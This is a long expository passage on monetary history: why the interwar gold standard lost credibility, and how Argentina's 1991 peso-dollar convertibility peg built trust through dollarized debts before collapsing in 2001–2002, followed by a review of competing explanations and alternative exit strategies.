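*Golden Fetters* (Eichengreen, 1992) explains the change through politics. In its account, the prewar gold standard depended on investors trusting governments to stay on gold and on central banks helping each other in a crisis. Governments could put gold first because the workers who lost their jobs when interest rates rose had little political power. After the war, far more people could vote, and unions and labor parties pressed governments to protect employment, so investors could see that a government might give up gold to save jobs. Disputes over war debts and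 reparations also made it harder for central banks to help each other.

A modest loss of confidence can have a large effect. The buyer who pays 80 cents in gold for a one-dollar note, again, expects to gain 5.7 percent a year if the note returns to its full gold value in four years. If the buyer sees only a one-in-four chance of that, and expects the note to stay at 80 cents otherwise, the expected gain falls to about 1.5 percent a year. Any risk of a further fall could turn that into a loss. People then sell a weakening currency instead of buying it, and suspending convertibility has the same effect as abandoning it.

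Michael Bordo and Harold James reach a similar view in VoxEU's *EZ crisis and historical trilemmas*, which lists fixed exchange rates, free movement of capital and democratization together as one of the combinations that became impossible after the war. The strong American opposition to the return to gold in the 1870s is also consistent with this view.

Eichengreen's account of what voters wanted fits France less well. France was a democracy, yet its public opposed devaluation for years because it remembered inflation. Eichengreen and Temin (1997), in *The Gold Standard and the Great Depression*, also stress leaders' beliefs. They argue that leaders were so attached to gold that mass politics defeated them only after the Depression had taken hold. James Ashley Morrison, in his study of Britain's departure from gold, treats the rise of social democracy as part of the conventional explanation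 and gives more weight to ideas.

Bernanke and James report that forward exchange rates showed little expectation of devaluation until just before it happened, which suggests that currency traders had not doubted the gold parities all along. Britain's departure from gold in 1931 was also a poor test of the old escape clause, because the clause covered major wars rather than financial crises, whose causes are harder to verify. Britain might have had trouble convincing investors that it would return to gold even with a nineteenth-century electorate, and once its economy began to recover, it had little reason to try.

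### Was it a real gold standard?

Some economists deny that these events count against gold. The Cato Institute (2020) presents their case, drawing on Lawrence H. White, Milton Friedman and others. White defines a genuine gold standard as one in which the currency unit is a weight of gold and the public's demand for money determines the quantity of money. Between the wars, central bankers instead managed the money supply at their discretion while the government fixed a price for gold. Friedman called such an arrangement a "pseudo gold standard".

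In August 1931 the Federal Reserve held $3.5 billion in gold, more than double its legal requirement, and even in March 1933 it held over $1 billion more than the law required. It could also have suspended the requirement. Friedman argued that if either the United States or France had followed the rules of the gold standard, the money supply would have grown substantially in every country on gold.

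Bernanke and James accept part of this, calling the first contractions in both countries "largely self-inflicted wounds". Temin disagrees about what came next. He thinks that once deflation had begun, even the Federal Reserve would have lost too much gold if it had tried to rescue the banks alone. Eichengreen (2002), in *Still Fettered After All These Years*, says the nearest thing to a consensus combines the two views, with central banks making mistakes and the international system spreading the damage.

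The contrast with the period before 1914 is also less sharp than White's definition suggests. The United States had no central bank then, but Britain, France and Germany did. Bordo and Schwartz cite research showing that, outside Britain, central banks often broke the supposed rules by failing to adjust interest rates when gold flowed in or out. The Bank of England avoided hoarding gold because it was a profit-making company and gold in its vaults earned no interest. Its interwar counterparts in Paris and Washington lacked this useful incentive.

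The "pseudo gold standard" argument applies best to the United States and France, which had gold to spare and chose not to use it. It applies much less well to countries short of gold, such as Germany and Austria. Their central banks had little discretion to misuse, and to keep the parity they had to tighten credit while domestic banks were failing.

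## How Argentina made its dollar peg credible, 1991 to 2000

In April 1991 Argentina fixed its currency to the dollar by law and gave up almost all its power to create money for banks in trouble, much the same restriction that central banks had faced in the early 1930s. Argentines had seen so many monetary promises fail that they had little trust in one the government could easily change.

### Hyperinflation and the convertibility law

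An earlier program, the Austral Plan of 1985, introduced a new currency, the austral, and froze prices, wages and utility rates. Inflation slowed for a while, then rose again. The economy shrank by an average of 0.7 percent a year from 1981 to 1989, according to *International Borrowing and Macroeconomic Performance in Argentina* (Dominguez and Tesar, 2005). In 1989 inflation went out of control, crowds rioted and looted, and Carlos Menem became president in July, six months ahead of schedule. *Great Expectations and Hard Times* (Galiani, Heymann and Tommasi, 2003) notes that hyperinflation disrupted even everyday purchases and that credit for longer than a few weeks had almost disappeared.

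Menem's economy minister, Domingo Cavallo, responded with a plan that Congress passed in 1991 as the convertibility law (Congreso Nacional, 1991, *Ley 23.928, conocida como ley de Convertibilidad*). The law required the central bank to sell dollars for 10,000 australes each and to withdraw the australes it received. In January 1992 one new peso replaced 10,000 australes (Carrino, 2014, *Una lectura austriaca de la ley de convertibilidad en la Argentina*), so one peso equaled one dollar.

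The central bank also had to hold reserves worth at least 100 percent of the monetary base, meaning currency and banks' deposits at the central bank. But *Living and Dying with Hard Pegs* (de la Torre, Levy Yeyati and Schmukler, 2003) reports that up to a third of the reserves could be Argentine government bonds, provided that they were in dollars and traded internationally. With a monetary base of 9 billion pesos, for example, the central bank needed $6 billion in foreign assets and could hold the other $3 billion in Argentine bonds. This let it help banks a little by lending them new pesos against bonds. But the bonds counted at their market price, which was likely to fall in a crisis. A fall of 20 percent would have removed $600 million of the backing in this example.

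The law had no escape clause for wars, banking panics or any other emergency. It fixed the price at which the central bank sold dollars but let the bank buy them at the market price, so a dollar could cost less than one peso but never more. Cavallo used to insist that letting the peso rise above the dollar was the only lawful way out of the peg. A government that wanted to devalue would need a new law.

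Argentina was a poor candidate for a dollar peg because it faced different shocks from the United States and did much of its trade with countries whose currencies moved against the dollar. Galiani and colleagues explain the choice with the reasoning of Flood and Isard's model, in which a government should make a rule harder to leave when the temptation to inflate is strong and large shocks are unlikely. In 1991 the harm from discretionary policy was obvious, while future shocks were probably harder to picture. A tight rule would also bring benefits quickly, while its dangers would take some years to appear.

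### What improved

Dominguez and Tesar report that inflation averaged just under 10 percent a year from 1991 to 1994, down from nearly 400 percent, and almost zero from 1995 to 1998. The economy grew by an average of 6.4 percent a year from 1991 to 1998, compared with 3.7 percent for Latin America. People also began to trust banks again, and deposits rose from 17 percent of GDP at the end of 1994 to 26 percent at the end of 1998.

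The peg's contribution to the growth is hard to isolate because the government was also cutting tariffs, selling state companies and restructuring its foreign debt, while foreign investors were putting money into emerging economies generally. De la Torre and colleagues argue that low inflation made many of these reforms politically possible, which would make the peg indirectly responsible for some of the growth. But growth was fastest early on, when the economy was recovering from a collapse. It averaged 9.1 percent in the first four years, which implies roughly 4 percent in the next four, not far above the regional average. Unemployment stayed high, and by the late 1990s only the richest households had higher real incomes per person than in mid-1994.

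### The doubts of 1992 and the run of 1995

Investors first questioned the peg in 1992. Imports had overtaken exports, and a minister mentioned at an academic meeting that a basket of currencies might one day replace the dollar as the anchor. Share prices fell sharply, interest rates rose, and peso deposits stopped growing while dollar deposits kept rising. The government responded with financial measures that tied the currency more closely to the dollar, which Galiani and colleagues call doubling the bet.

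A much harder test followed when Mexico devalued in December 1994 and investors pulled money out of most of Latin America. Argentine bank deposits fell by almost 20 percent within weeks. Many people withdrew pesos or moved them into dollar accounts, and the central bank lost 18 percent of its reserves in the first half of 1995.

Since the central bank could not simply print pesos for the banks, the authorities had to find money elsewhere. They lowered the reserves banks had to keep against deposits, which freed cash to pay depositors. In March the government raised $7 billion by selling bonds and borrowing from the IMF, the World Bank and a regional development bank. In April it introduced deposit insurance of up to $20,000 per person. The run ended around the time Menem won re-election in May, after campaigning as the candidate who would keep the peg. The economy shrank by 3.6 percent that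 year but grew by 5.4 percent in 1996.

Galiani and colleagues think the government could have used this shock to leave the peg without much damage to its reputation. Everyone could see the shock, and Argentina had not caused it, so it met Eichengreen and Wyplosz's two conditions for using an escape clause. But an exit would have suggested that the economy was too weak for the peg, and many people already had dollar debts. In a March 1995 poll, 80 percent of respondents opposed devaluation and 5 percent supported it.

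Surviving the run strengthened the peg's reputation, and many people concluded that a firm government could defend it against almost anything. The episode doesn't support so strong a conclusion. Galiani and colleagues think the foreign loans were probably essential to the recovery, and conditions abroad allowed Argentina to increase its exports rapidly. Argentina had not yet had to maintain the peg through a long recession without outside help.

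Argentina's authorities learned that a country without a full lender of last resort needs unusually strong banks. They closed or merged weak banks, sold many public ones and allowed more foreign ownership.

| | 1994 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of banks | 166 | 89 |
| Public banks | 32 | 15 |
| Foreign banks' share of assets | 15% | 73% |

By 1998 banks had to keep reserves equal to 20 percent of most deposits maturing in under 90 days. The central bank also had an agreement with a group of international banks that let it sell them Argentine bonds for dollars in an emergency and buy the bonds back later. A World Bank study ranked Argentina's bank regulation joint second among emerging economies, behind Singapore. At the end of 2000 the central bank and the commercial banks together held liquid foreign assets worth about 39 percent of deposits, enough to survive a larger run than the one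 in 1995. These reserves protected depositors who wanted dollars back while the peg held, but they did much less to protect borrowers who earned pesos and owed dollars if the peg broke.

### How exit costs made the peg credible

De la Torre and colleagues trace this danger to the way the peg won trust. People are more likely to believe in a peg if breaking it would be very costly, so a government that needs their trust has a reason to let those costs rise. It also has a reason to avoid precautions, because people may see any protection against devaluation as a sign that the government expects to devalue.

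Government borrowing is one example. Argentina sold no peso bonds at home and borrowed in dollars instead. Investors feared devaluation and wanted higher interest on pesos than on dollars. Since a devaluation would not have increased the number of pesos owed on peso bonds, paying the extra interest would have made the government appear to be insuring itself against breaking its own promise. Borrowing in dollars also cost less.

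Electricity, gas and telephone companies had similar doubts when the government privatized them. Their customers earned pesos, but the new owners wanted income that would keep its dollar value. The government let them set tariffs in dollars and linked their price caps to US prices instead of Argentine consumer prices. This reassured the companies by moving the risk to their customers, whose bills in pesos would rise if the peso fell against the dollar.

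Dollar mortgages spread the risk to households. Regulators could have required banks to hold more capital against dollar loans to people who earned pesos, since those borrowers might be unable to repay after a devaluation. De la Torre and colleagues find that the authorities avoided such rules because adopting them would have cast doubt on the peg.

One rule may even have favored dollar loans. Banks had to hold more capital against loans with high interest rates, on the theory that a high rate indicated a risky borrower. But peso rates were also higher because of the risk of devaluation. Regulators at first allowed for this with a separate scale for each currency. Under the 1996 scales, a peso loan at 18 percent received the same risk weight as a dollar loan at 14 percent. From January 2000 a single scale covered both currencies, with higher thresholds only for personal loans, credit cards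 and overdrafts. For other lending, the weight on that peso loan was now 10 percent higher than on the dollar loan.

The convertibility law also encouraged dollar contracts by banning indexation, which adjusts payments for inflation. A lender who distrusted the peso could not link a peso loan to consumer prices, but could lend in dollars. By 1994 over 60 percent of time deposits and half of loans to the private sector were in dollars. In 1998 and 1999, firms whose products did not compete internationally, such as construction companies, owed a larger share of their debts in dollars than firms that produced traded goods. People still did most of their everyday business in pesos, and for most of the decade well under 10 percent of checking deposits were in dollars.

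A household that earns 2,000 pesos a month and owes $500 a month on its mortgage spends a quarter of its income on the payment when a dollar costs one peso, half when it costs two, and three-quarters when it costs three. When many such households stop paying, their bank is in trouble because it still owes dollars to its depositors. The bank can fail even if it matched every dollar deposit with a dollar loan, because its borrowers earn pesos.

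Dollar debts made people fear devaluation, and that fear helped keep the peg in place. De la Torre and colleagues therefore call dollarization "a crucial ingredient in the convertibility scheme", though the scheme's designers had not intended it. Dominguez and Tesar describe a vicious circle in which rising exit costs made investors worry more about the effects of a devaluation, and the government raised those costs again to reassure them. Voters with dollar debts also put political pressure on the government to keep the peg. Even in January 2001, after two years of recession, 67 percent of respondents in one poll wanted the government to keep convertibility and 12 percent did not. But if fear of the exit costs failed to prevent a devaluation, households, firms and banks would bear much of them.

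It is less certain how much of this came from a wish to appear committed. The government also wanted growth, and Argentines had hoarded dollars during the years of instability. Galiani and colleagues report that officials saw dollar deposits and loans as a way to put those savings to use, and believed credit would stay scarce without them. The government might therefore have accepted dollar debts even if nobody had read precautions as signs of doubt. The signaling argument is strongest for peso bonds and bank rules, where the government could have hedged and declined to. But both motives discouraged hedging and left the same people exposed.

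Supporters of harder pegs, by contrast, argued in a Cato Institute proposal that uncertainty about the peso arose because Argentina's currency board was not orthodox, and they recommended replacing the peso with the dollar. The bonds among the reserves were one clear departure from a strict board. But a stricter board could not have guaranteed that a future Congress would keep the parity, and people would still have owed dollars under full dollarization if a recession reduced their incomes.

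### Small premiums and sudden jumps

The currency premium, the gap between interest rates on peso and dollar deposits, indicates how much people feared devaluation. To hold pesos for a year, a saver needs extra interest roughly equal to the chance of a devaluation times the fraction of its value the peso would lose.

Suppose that few people have dollar debts and savers see a 4 percent chance that the peso will lose a quarter of its value. The premium is then about 1 percentage point. Now suppose that dollar debts are common. The government will try harder to avoid devaluing, but a devaluation would be more chaotic, so savers see a 1 percent chance that the peso will lose 60 percent. The premium drops to about 0.6 points. If bad news raises the chance of devaluation to 10 percent in both cases, the premium jumps to 2.5 points where dollar debts are rare and to 6 points where they are common.

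These numbers are only an illustration, but Argentina's premium behaved similarly, with a remarkably low minimum and steep rises during financial turmoil. De la Torre and colleagues add that if leaving the peg would be ruinous, there is more scope for multiple equilibria, because depositors who fear that devaluation will break their bank have reason to withdraw before others do.

Their evidence is how the premium moved over time, but the premium also reflected the risk that banks would fail to repay. Argentina faced major foreign shocks in 1994 and 1995, when Mexico devalued, and again in 1998 and 1999, when Russia defaulted and Brazil devalued. The premium might have jumped at those times even if Argentina had had fewer dollar debts. A better test would compare Argentina with a similarly exposed country that had a hard peg but few such debts. Still, the mechanism explains why a small premium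 in calm years did not mean that savers thought an exit from the peg would be mild.

### Borrowing instead of printing

Supporters of hard pegs also expected them to improve public finances. They reasoned that a government that could not print money to cover a deficit would eventually have to raise taxes or cut spending.

The national government's deficit averaged about 6 percent of GDP from 1982 to 1990. It was 3 percent in 1990 and 0.8 percent in 1994, or 1.1 percent excluding privatization proceeds. The government collected taxes more effectively, and Galiani and colleagues note that deficits did not become particularly large until revenues collapsed.

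Part of the borrowing also filled a gap left by a 1994 pension reform, which let workers send their contributions to private funds. The government lost revenue of about 1.5 percent of GDP while it went on paying existing pensioners, though it could expect to pay smaller pensions later. Most of the new bonds promised fixed payments in dollars, whereas the old pension promises had not fixed exact amounts. The reform therefore made the government's long-term obligations more visible but also harder to reduce in a crisis.

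De la Torre and colleagues argue that a hard peg does not create discipline by itself. Argentina could borrow easily at home and abroad during the good years, so the ban on printing money put little pressure on its budget. They cite Guillermo Perry and Luis Servén, who adjusted for the business cycle and found that federal policy was too expansionary from 1996 to 1998. Provincial governments weakened control further because they decided how to spend money raised largely by the central government and could issue their own bonds.

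Galiani and colleagues argue that households, investors and officials all mistook temporarily high incomes for permanent ones. Private consumption rose by nearly 40 percent in real terms between 1990 and 1994, and lenders kept financing the government for most of the decade. The peg contributed to the mistake because a stable exchange rate made incomes look dependable in dollars.

The disagreement is partly about what standard to judge fiscal policy by. Deficits were smaller than in the 1980s, and for most of the decade the government did not finance them by printing money. But a country that could not devalue needed room to borrow in a recession, and Argentina did not build up surpluses while the economy was growing. Public debt rose from less than 40 percent of GDP in 1997 to over 50 percent by the end of 2000. Because most of the debt was in dollars, a fall in the peso would push that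 ratio much higher, just as households and firms were struggling with dollar debts of their own.

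## How Argentina's peg collapsed, 2001 to 2002

Argentina went into recession in the second half of 1998, when Russia's default made investors wary of lending to emerging economies. In January 1999 Brazil, Argentina's largest trading partner, let its currency fall. Argentina could not devalue too without repealing the convertibility law and raising the peso cost of its dollar debts. It kept the peg for three more years and gave it up in January 2002, after a bank run, riots and a government default.

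### Overvaluation, recession and debt

The dollar was rising against most currencies, and the peso rose with it. *The Argentine Collapse* (Hausmann and Velasco, 2002) calculates that Brazil's devaluation raised the peso's average value against the currencies of Argentina's trading partners by 14 percent. Argentine goods exports to Brazil fell from $7.9 billion in 1998 to $5.7 billion in 1999, according to *Argentina's Economic Crisis* (Saxton, 2003), a study for the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee. Perry and Servén estimated that the peso was overvalued by about 50 percent by 2000. Other estimates differed, but de la Torre and colleagues report that most observers in Argentina and abroad thought the peso was overvalued.

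With the exchange rate fixed, Argentine prices had to fall relative to foreign prices to correct the overvaluation. Undoing a 50 percent overvaluation takes a relative fall of one-third. From 1999 to 2001, Argentine consumer prices fell by about 4 percent in total. Even this mild deflation hurt borrowers who sold their goods or labor at home.

The recession also reduced tax revenue, so the government had to borrow more. At the end of 2000 its debt was just over 50 percent of GDP, which was not high for Latin America, but that figure valued Argentine output at one dollar per peso. If a government owes $50 billion and its economy produces 100 billion pesos a year, its debt is 50 percent of GDP at one peso per dollar and 75 percent at 1.5 pesos per dollar. Perry and Servén calculated that using a realistic exchange rate added 24 percentage points to Argentina's debt ratio in 2001. To stay solvent,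 the government would have needed an annual budget surplus before interest about 2 points higher than the official ratio implied.

De la Torre and colleagues call this a currency-growth-debt trap. Higher taxes might reassure lenders but would deepen the recession. A devaluation would help exporters but increase the debt. If the government did nothing, lenders would charge more each year, firms would invest less, and the debt would keep growing faster than the economy.

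### Cavallo's attempts to save the peg

Fernando de la Rúa, who became president in December 1999, raised taxes in January 2000, hoping that a smaller deficit would lower interest rates. The economy kept shrinking, and by late 2000 private lenders would no longer finance the government. In December the government announced a $40 billion rescue package led by the IMF. Half of it consisted of unspecified deals with private markets, and only about $12 billion was new money.

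In March 2001 a new economy minister, Ricardo López Murphy, proposed spending cuts of less than 1 percent of GDP a year. Several cabinet ministers resigned in protest, and he lost his post after two weeks. De la Rúa replaced him with Domingo Cavallo, who had designed the peg ten years earlier, and Congress gave Cavallo special powers.

Cavallo tried to give the economy some of the benefits of a devaluation without devaluing. He taxed imports and subsidized exports, which helped producers compete but did not change what anyone owed in dollars. In April he proposed linking the peso to a basket of half a dollar and half a euro. The switch would wait until the euro, then worth less than a dollar, rose to equal it, so the peso would still be worth a dollar at the switch. In June he let most exporters use the basket rate immediately. With the euro at 85 cents, for example, the basket is worth 92.5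 cents, so an exporter gets about 1.08 pesos per dollar instead of one.

The dollar-euro basket suited Argentina's trade better than the dollar alone, but savers had relied on a promise that one peso would always buy one dollar. Investors took the plan as a step toward devaluation. Short-term interest rates jumped, and people began moving money out of the banks. Congress approved the basket in June, to take effect once the euro rose to a dollar, but that did not happen until July 2002, six months after the peg had ended.

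The government also weakened the limits on the central bank. In April it replaced the bank's president, Pedro Pou, whom investors saw as a strict defender of sound money, and amended the bank's charter. Bonds that the central bank accepted when it lent to other banks no longer counted toward the limit of one-third of reserves, so it could legally lend without limit against government debt. In practice, it stayed within the old limit for the rest of 2001.

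In the same month, the government pressed banks to buy $2 billion of its bonds and let them count the bonds toward their required liquid reserves. Claims on the government rose from 15 percent of bank assets at the end of 2000 to over 20 percent a year later, so a government default would also damage the banks. Cavallo also lowered reserve requirements, hoping banks would lend more. The authorities had done the same during the 1995 bank run without any obvious harm, but in 2001 people already doubted the government's commitment to the peg, and de la Torre and colleagues think the cut probably made them more anxious.

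By July the government could borrow only at ruinous interest rates. It adopted a rule against spending more than it collected, and cut federal wages and contracts by 13 percent. In September the IMF raised its total commitment to about $22 billion. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *The IMF and Argentina, 1991–2001* (2004) accepts that the first increase, in January, was a reasonable gamble that the cash shortage was temporary. It is much more critical of the decisions to keep lending in May and September. By then many people inside the IMF recognized that the debt, the peg or both were unsustainable, but its board approved the money without seeing an alternative plan.

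### Paper that circulated as money

Argentina's provinces and then the federal government paid bills with bonds printed in small denominations when they could no longer borrow enough. The province of Buenos Aires called its notes patacones, and the federal government called its notes lecops. People could use most of this paper to pay taxes at face value, so shops and employers accepted it, and it never traded more than 10 percent below ordinary pesos.

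By the end of December 2001, about 2.7 billion pesos' worth of quasi-currencies was in circulation, equal to 26 percent of ordinary pesos. This included 1 billion in Lecops and 0.8 billion in patacones. Three months later, the total had nearly doubled to 5.1 billion, or 37.5 percent of ordinary pesos.

The convertibility law still required the central bank to back its pesos with reserves, but it did not stop other public bodies from issuing something people would use as pesos. So even before Congress repealed the law, governments were printing money to cover their deficits, which the peg was meant to prevent. De la Torre and colleagues argue that full dollarization would not have stopped this either, because a government that can neither cut its deficit nor borrow will look for another way to pay.

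The notes had some economic benefit. Because they were worth slightly less than pesos, employers who paid wages in them reduced their labor costs without cutting the stated wage. But the discount was at most 10 percent, which could correct only a small part of the overvaluation.

### What depositors were running from

Depositors in a bank run may be fleeing weak banks or a currency they expect to fall. To find out which was happening in Argentina, de la Torre and colleagues studied the 50 largest banks, which held 98 percent of private deposits. Peso deposits began to fall after February 2001, while dollar deposits held up until the second half of the year. By the end of November, deposits were below their December 2000 level at 47 of the 50 banks.

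The average bank had lost 34 percent of its peso checking and savings deposits and about 40 percent of its peso fixed-term deposits. Its dollar checking and savings deposits had grown by 25 percent, while its dollar fixed-term deposits had fallen by 5 percent. Foreign-owned banks lost 19 percent of their total deposits on average, about as much as local private banks (20 percent) and public banks (17 percent), even though they were supposed to be the safest because their parent companies could support them.

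The researchers also modeled each bank's monthly deposit growth using characteristics such as its capital and bad loans, and an effect for each month that was common to all banks. They then divided the variation explained by bank characteristics alone by the variation explained by the whole model. This share fell from 19.2 percent in 1997 to 1999 to 3.6 percent in 2000 and 2001 for peso deposits, and from 10.3 to 1.2 percent for dollar deposits.

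These shares overstate how much bank quality mattered before the crisis. The model explained 5 percent of the variation in peso deposits in the earlier period and 7 percent in the later one, so bank characteristics accounted for about 1 percent of all variation even in calm years. The breadth of the withdrawals and the contrast between peso and dollar accounts are better evidence than the model that people were not simply avoiding bad banks.

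Peso deposits fell as the gap between peso and dollar interest rates widened, which suggests that fear of devaluation drove the withdrawals. Dollar time deposits followed the government's borrowing costs more closely. De la Torre and colleagues conclude that people first moved out of the peso, and then out of the banks once they feared that a devaluation would ruin the banks and lead the government to seize deposits. But withdrawals also push interest rates up, so causation may have run the other way as well.

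The authorities froze deposits after a fall of only 19 percent, although the banking system's liquid reserves at the end of 2000 could have covered a fall about twice as large. One likely reason is that some banks had far more cash than others. As the run worsened, the government pressed private banks with spare cash to lend to banks that were running short, most of which were public. Any depositor could also draw on the same reserves, so people who withdrew time deposits used up money that others needed for everyday payments.

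### Freeze, default and forced conversion

On November 30, 2001, overnight interest rates on pesos averaged 689 percent. The next day Cavallo limited cash withdrawals to 250 pesos a week. People could still move money between banks, but many households and businesses could no longer make payments, and credit became scarce. On December 5 the IMF stopped lending because Argentina had missed its targets. Looting and protests on December 19 and 20 left 24 people dead, and both Cavallo and De la Rúa resigned. On December 23 an interim president, Adolfo Rodríguez Saá, defaulted on $50 billion owed to foreign private lenders.

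Congress then chose Eduardo Duhalde as president, and on January 6, 2002, a new law ended convertibility. The government set a rate of 1.40 pesos per dollar for certain transactions and let the market set the rate for the rest. A dollar cost around 2 pesos when the foreign exchange market fully reopened on February 11 and almost 4 by mid-year.

The government also rewrote contracts by decree. It converted dollar bank loans into pesos at 1 peso per dollar, and dollar deposits at 1.40 pesos per dollar. At a market rate of 2 pesos per dollar, a borrower who owed $10,000 now owed 10,000 pesos, worth $5,000. A saver with $10,000 in the bank now had 14,000 pesos, worth $7,000, and could not withdraw most of it. The government postponed repayment of time deposits as well.

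The conversion protected many of the people exposed by the dollar debts of the 1990s. Once a dollar cost 3 pesos, a household with a $500 monthly mortgage payment would have owed 1,500 pesos a month. After the conversion it owed 500, plus any later adjustment for inflation, and its bank bore the loss. A bank with $100 million in dollar loans and the same amount in dollar deposits now had loans worth 100 million pesos and owed depositors 140 million. The government promised the banks bonds worth an estimated 14.6 billion pesos in compensation, which put the cost on taxpayers when the state was already in default.

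Depositors' losses depended largely on when they got their money back. The government adjusted converted deposits for inflation, and the peso later recovered somewhat. Saxton estimates that dollar savers could recover 80 to 85 percent of their original savings when the last part of the freeze began to lift in April 2003. Shareholders and creditors of the utility companies saw no similar recovery after the government cancelled the companies' right to set prices in dollars in 2002.

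### What the collapse cost

The table gives Saxton's figures for the five years around the collapse.

| | 1998 | 1999 | 2000 | 2001 | 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in output per person | 2.5% | −4.6% | −1.7% | −7.0% | −10.8% |
| Unemployment | 12.4% | 13.8% | 14.7% | 18.3% | 23.6% |
| Poverty in greater Buenos Aires | 25.9% | 26.7% | 28.9% | 35.4% | 54.3% |
| Consumer price inflation | 0.7% | −1.8% | −0.7% | −1.5% | 41.0% |

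Output per person fell by about 13 percent during the last three years of the peg and by another 11 percent in the year after it ended. Argentina therefore lost about as much output defending the peg as breaking it, although the deposit freeze and default began before the end of 2001. Poverty rose much more steeply after the break, as inflation cut real wages by almost 24 percent. Unemployment in 2002 drops to 17.8 percent if people in emergency work programs are counted as employed.

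Saxton puts the total fall in output at 28 percent from its 1998 peak to its 2002 low. The annual figures above imply a fall of about 22 percent per person. A fall from the best quarter to the worst will usually be larger than one between yearly averages, which may account for part of the difference.

The economy began to recover around August 2002, about seven months after the devaluation, much as European economies did after leaving the gold standard in the 1930s. In the first quarter of 2003, output was 5.2 percent higher than a year earlier, according to preliminary figures. Inflation stayed far below its 1989 level, and by June 2003 a dollar cost about 2.90 pesos. But banks were barely lending, and savers who had lost money in the conversion had good reason not to deposit more.

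### The dispute over causes

Michael Mussa, a former IMF chief economist, argued that the fundamental cause of the crisis was the "chronic inability of the Argentine authorities to run a responsible fiscal policy" (quoted in *Argentina's Financial Crisis*, de la Torre, Levy Yeyati and Schmukler, 2002). Public debt grew by $15 billion even in the boom years of 1996 to 1998. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office largely agrees, and blames Argentine policymakers for failing to match their budgets to the exchange rate regime they had chosen. It adds that the government missed its deficit target every year from 1994, and that the IMF kept excusing the misses.

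Hausmann and Velasco reply that the recession caused most of the budget trouble. The federal government's surplus before interest, excluding the pension system, rose from 1.3 percent of GDP in 1995 to 3.3 percent in 2000. About half of the increase in debt over those years came from buying financial assets and formally recognizing old obligations. In their simple simulation, where the economy grows by 3 percent a year from late 1998, public debt stays below 40 percent of GDP instead of approaching 50 percent by early 2001.

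The simulation shows how much the recession damaged the budget, but it assumes growth that Argentina did not achieve. It also requires foreigners to finance a current account deficit (the gap between what a country earns abroad and what it spends there) of over 6 percent of GDP every year. Hausmann and Velasco doubt that lenders would have lent that much, which is why they look for the cause in foreign credit.

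Guillermo Calvo, Alejandro Izquierdo and Ernesto Talvi argue that capital suddenly stopped flowing to emerging economies after Russia's default in 1998, and that Argentina suffered badly because it had large dollar debts and little foreign trade. Perry and Servén found evidence against part of this account. They found that the slowdown in capital flows hit Argentina less severely than other Latin American countries in 1999, and that the sharp reversal in 2000 and 2001 was mainly a response to problems within Argentina.

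Hausmann and Velasco think lenders withdrew because they expected Argentina to export less in future and so to have less income for repaying its debts. In their model, the amount that foreigners will lend, L, depends on expected exports. When that amount falls, output changes by

ΔY = [γ/(1 − γ)] × ΔL

where γ is the share of private spending that goes to domestic goods. Firms that cannot borrow invest less, and incomes fall until the country imports no more than it can pay for. In a fairly closed economy with γ = 0.8, each dollar of lost lending reduces output by 4 dollars. In a more open one with γ = 0.5, it reduces output by only 1 dollar, because people cut back more on imports and less on domestic goods.

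Export and bond data support this account. Export volumes grew by over 14 percent a year from 1993 to September 1998, then stalled. Investors also demanded a growing premium on Argentine bonds over Mexican ones as the Argentine peso rose against other currencies. But until early 2001, investors still considered Argentina a safer borrower than Brazil, which is surprising if they had lost faith in its prospects two years earlier.

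This fits well with Galiani and colleagues' explanation that Argentines and their lenders mistook the high incomes of the mid-1990s for permanent ones. A debt can be reasonable when everyone expects rapid growth and become unpayable when they revise their forecasts. The explanation also makes the fiscal argument less clear-cut, because a budget that looked prudent in 1997 may look reckless only in hindsight. The explanation's weakness is that it is hard to measure what people expected or to tell an honest mistake from wishful thinking.

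Steve Hanke and Kurt Schuler, economists who had urged Argentina to adopt the dollar, argue that the collapse doesn't count against currency boards because Argentina never had a true one. Saxton gives the evidence. An orthodox board buys and sells at one fixed rate and holds reserves equal to 100 percent of its money or slightly more. Argentina fixed only the rate at which the central bank sold dollars, and from June 2001 it gave exporters a different rate. In 2000 its net foreign reserves ranged from 156 to 195 percent of the monetary base, partly because the central bank also held money for other purposes.

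Saxton also doubts that the peso was overvalued, and the dollar value of Argentina's goods exports was in fact slightly higher in 2001 than in 1998. He blames the tax increases of 2000 and 2001 for turning an ordinary recession into a depression, and Cavallo's changes to the monetary system for destroying confidence. Output had briefly recovered in the last quarter of 1999, just before the first tax increase, which is consistent with his view.

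Argentina's departures from an orthodox currency board explain the panic of 2001 better than they explain the recession that preceded it. Most of the damaging changes came after more than two years of recession, and savers had no reason to doubt the peso's backing, because reserves were well above 100 percent. Under a stricter board, Cavallo would have lacked some of the powers that frightened investors, but Argentine goods would have been no cheaper in Brazil.

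### Other ways to leave the peg

Economists have proposed several ways to leave the peg that they think would have done less harm. All the proposals depend on guesses about how savers, lenders and voters would have reacted.

An early devaluation would have made Argentine goods competitive without years of deflation, but it would also have raised the peso value of dollar debts. Hausmann and Velasco's model gives a condition for when the benefit is larger. If foreign credit is limited, a devaluation raises output when

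X + γL > γD

Here X is current exports and D is the foreign debt due with interest. X, D and L are all in foreign currency. Suppose that γ = 0.8, X = 10 and D = 30. If foreigners will lend 20, the left side is 26 and the right side 24, so a devaluation helps. If they will lend only 15, the left side falls to 22 and the same devaluation reduces output. Devaluation may therefore become harmful if a government waits until credit has dried up.

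The condition may be too pessimistic, because the model holds the dollar value of exports fixed and so leaves out the extra sales a cheaper currency would bring. It may also be too optimistic, because the model has no banks and so leaves out bank runs. De la Torre and colleagues point to Ecuador, where many borrowers also owed dollars. After Ecuador let its currency float in 1999, devaluation and bankruptcies fed each other for a long time. Hausmann and Velasco think that leaving the peg soon after the 1995 crisis might have saved Argentina, but acknowledge that nobody would have considered it then, because the economy was growing again.

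Full dollarization would have removed the fear of devaluation that drove the run. When Ecuador announced in January 2000 that it would adopt the dollar, bank deposits began to rise, even though the government was in default and many large banks were insolvent. In their 2002 draft, de la Torre and colleagues argued that Argentina could probably have prevented the run by dollarizing before 2001. But Ecuador adopted the dollar after its own currency had collapsed, so its goods were already cheap. Argentina would have converted at one peso per dollar, which would have locked in the overvaluation and left deflation as the only way to correct it.

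By 2003 the same economists preferred a mixed system in which existing loans and deposits would stay in dollars, and the government would merge pesos, patacones and lecops into a new floating currency. People would use the new currency for wages, prices and new contracts. Savers would have less reason to withdraw their deposits, and labor costs could fall relative to the dollar without employers cutting wages in the new currency. Argentines' demand for pesos for everyday purchases stayed fairly stable even after the devaluation, which suggests they would have accepted such a currency.

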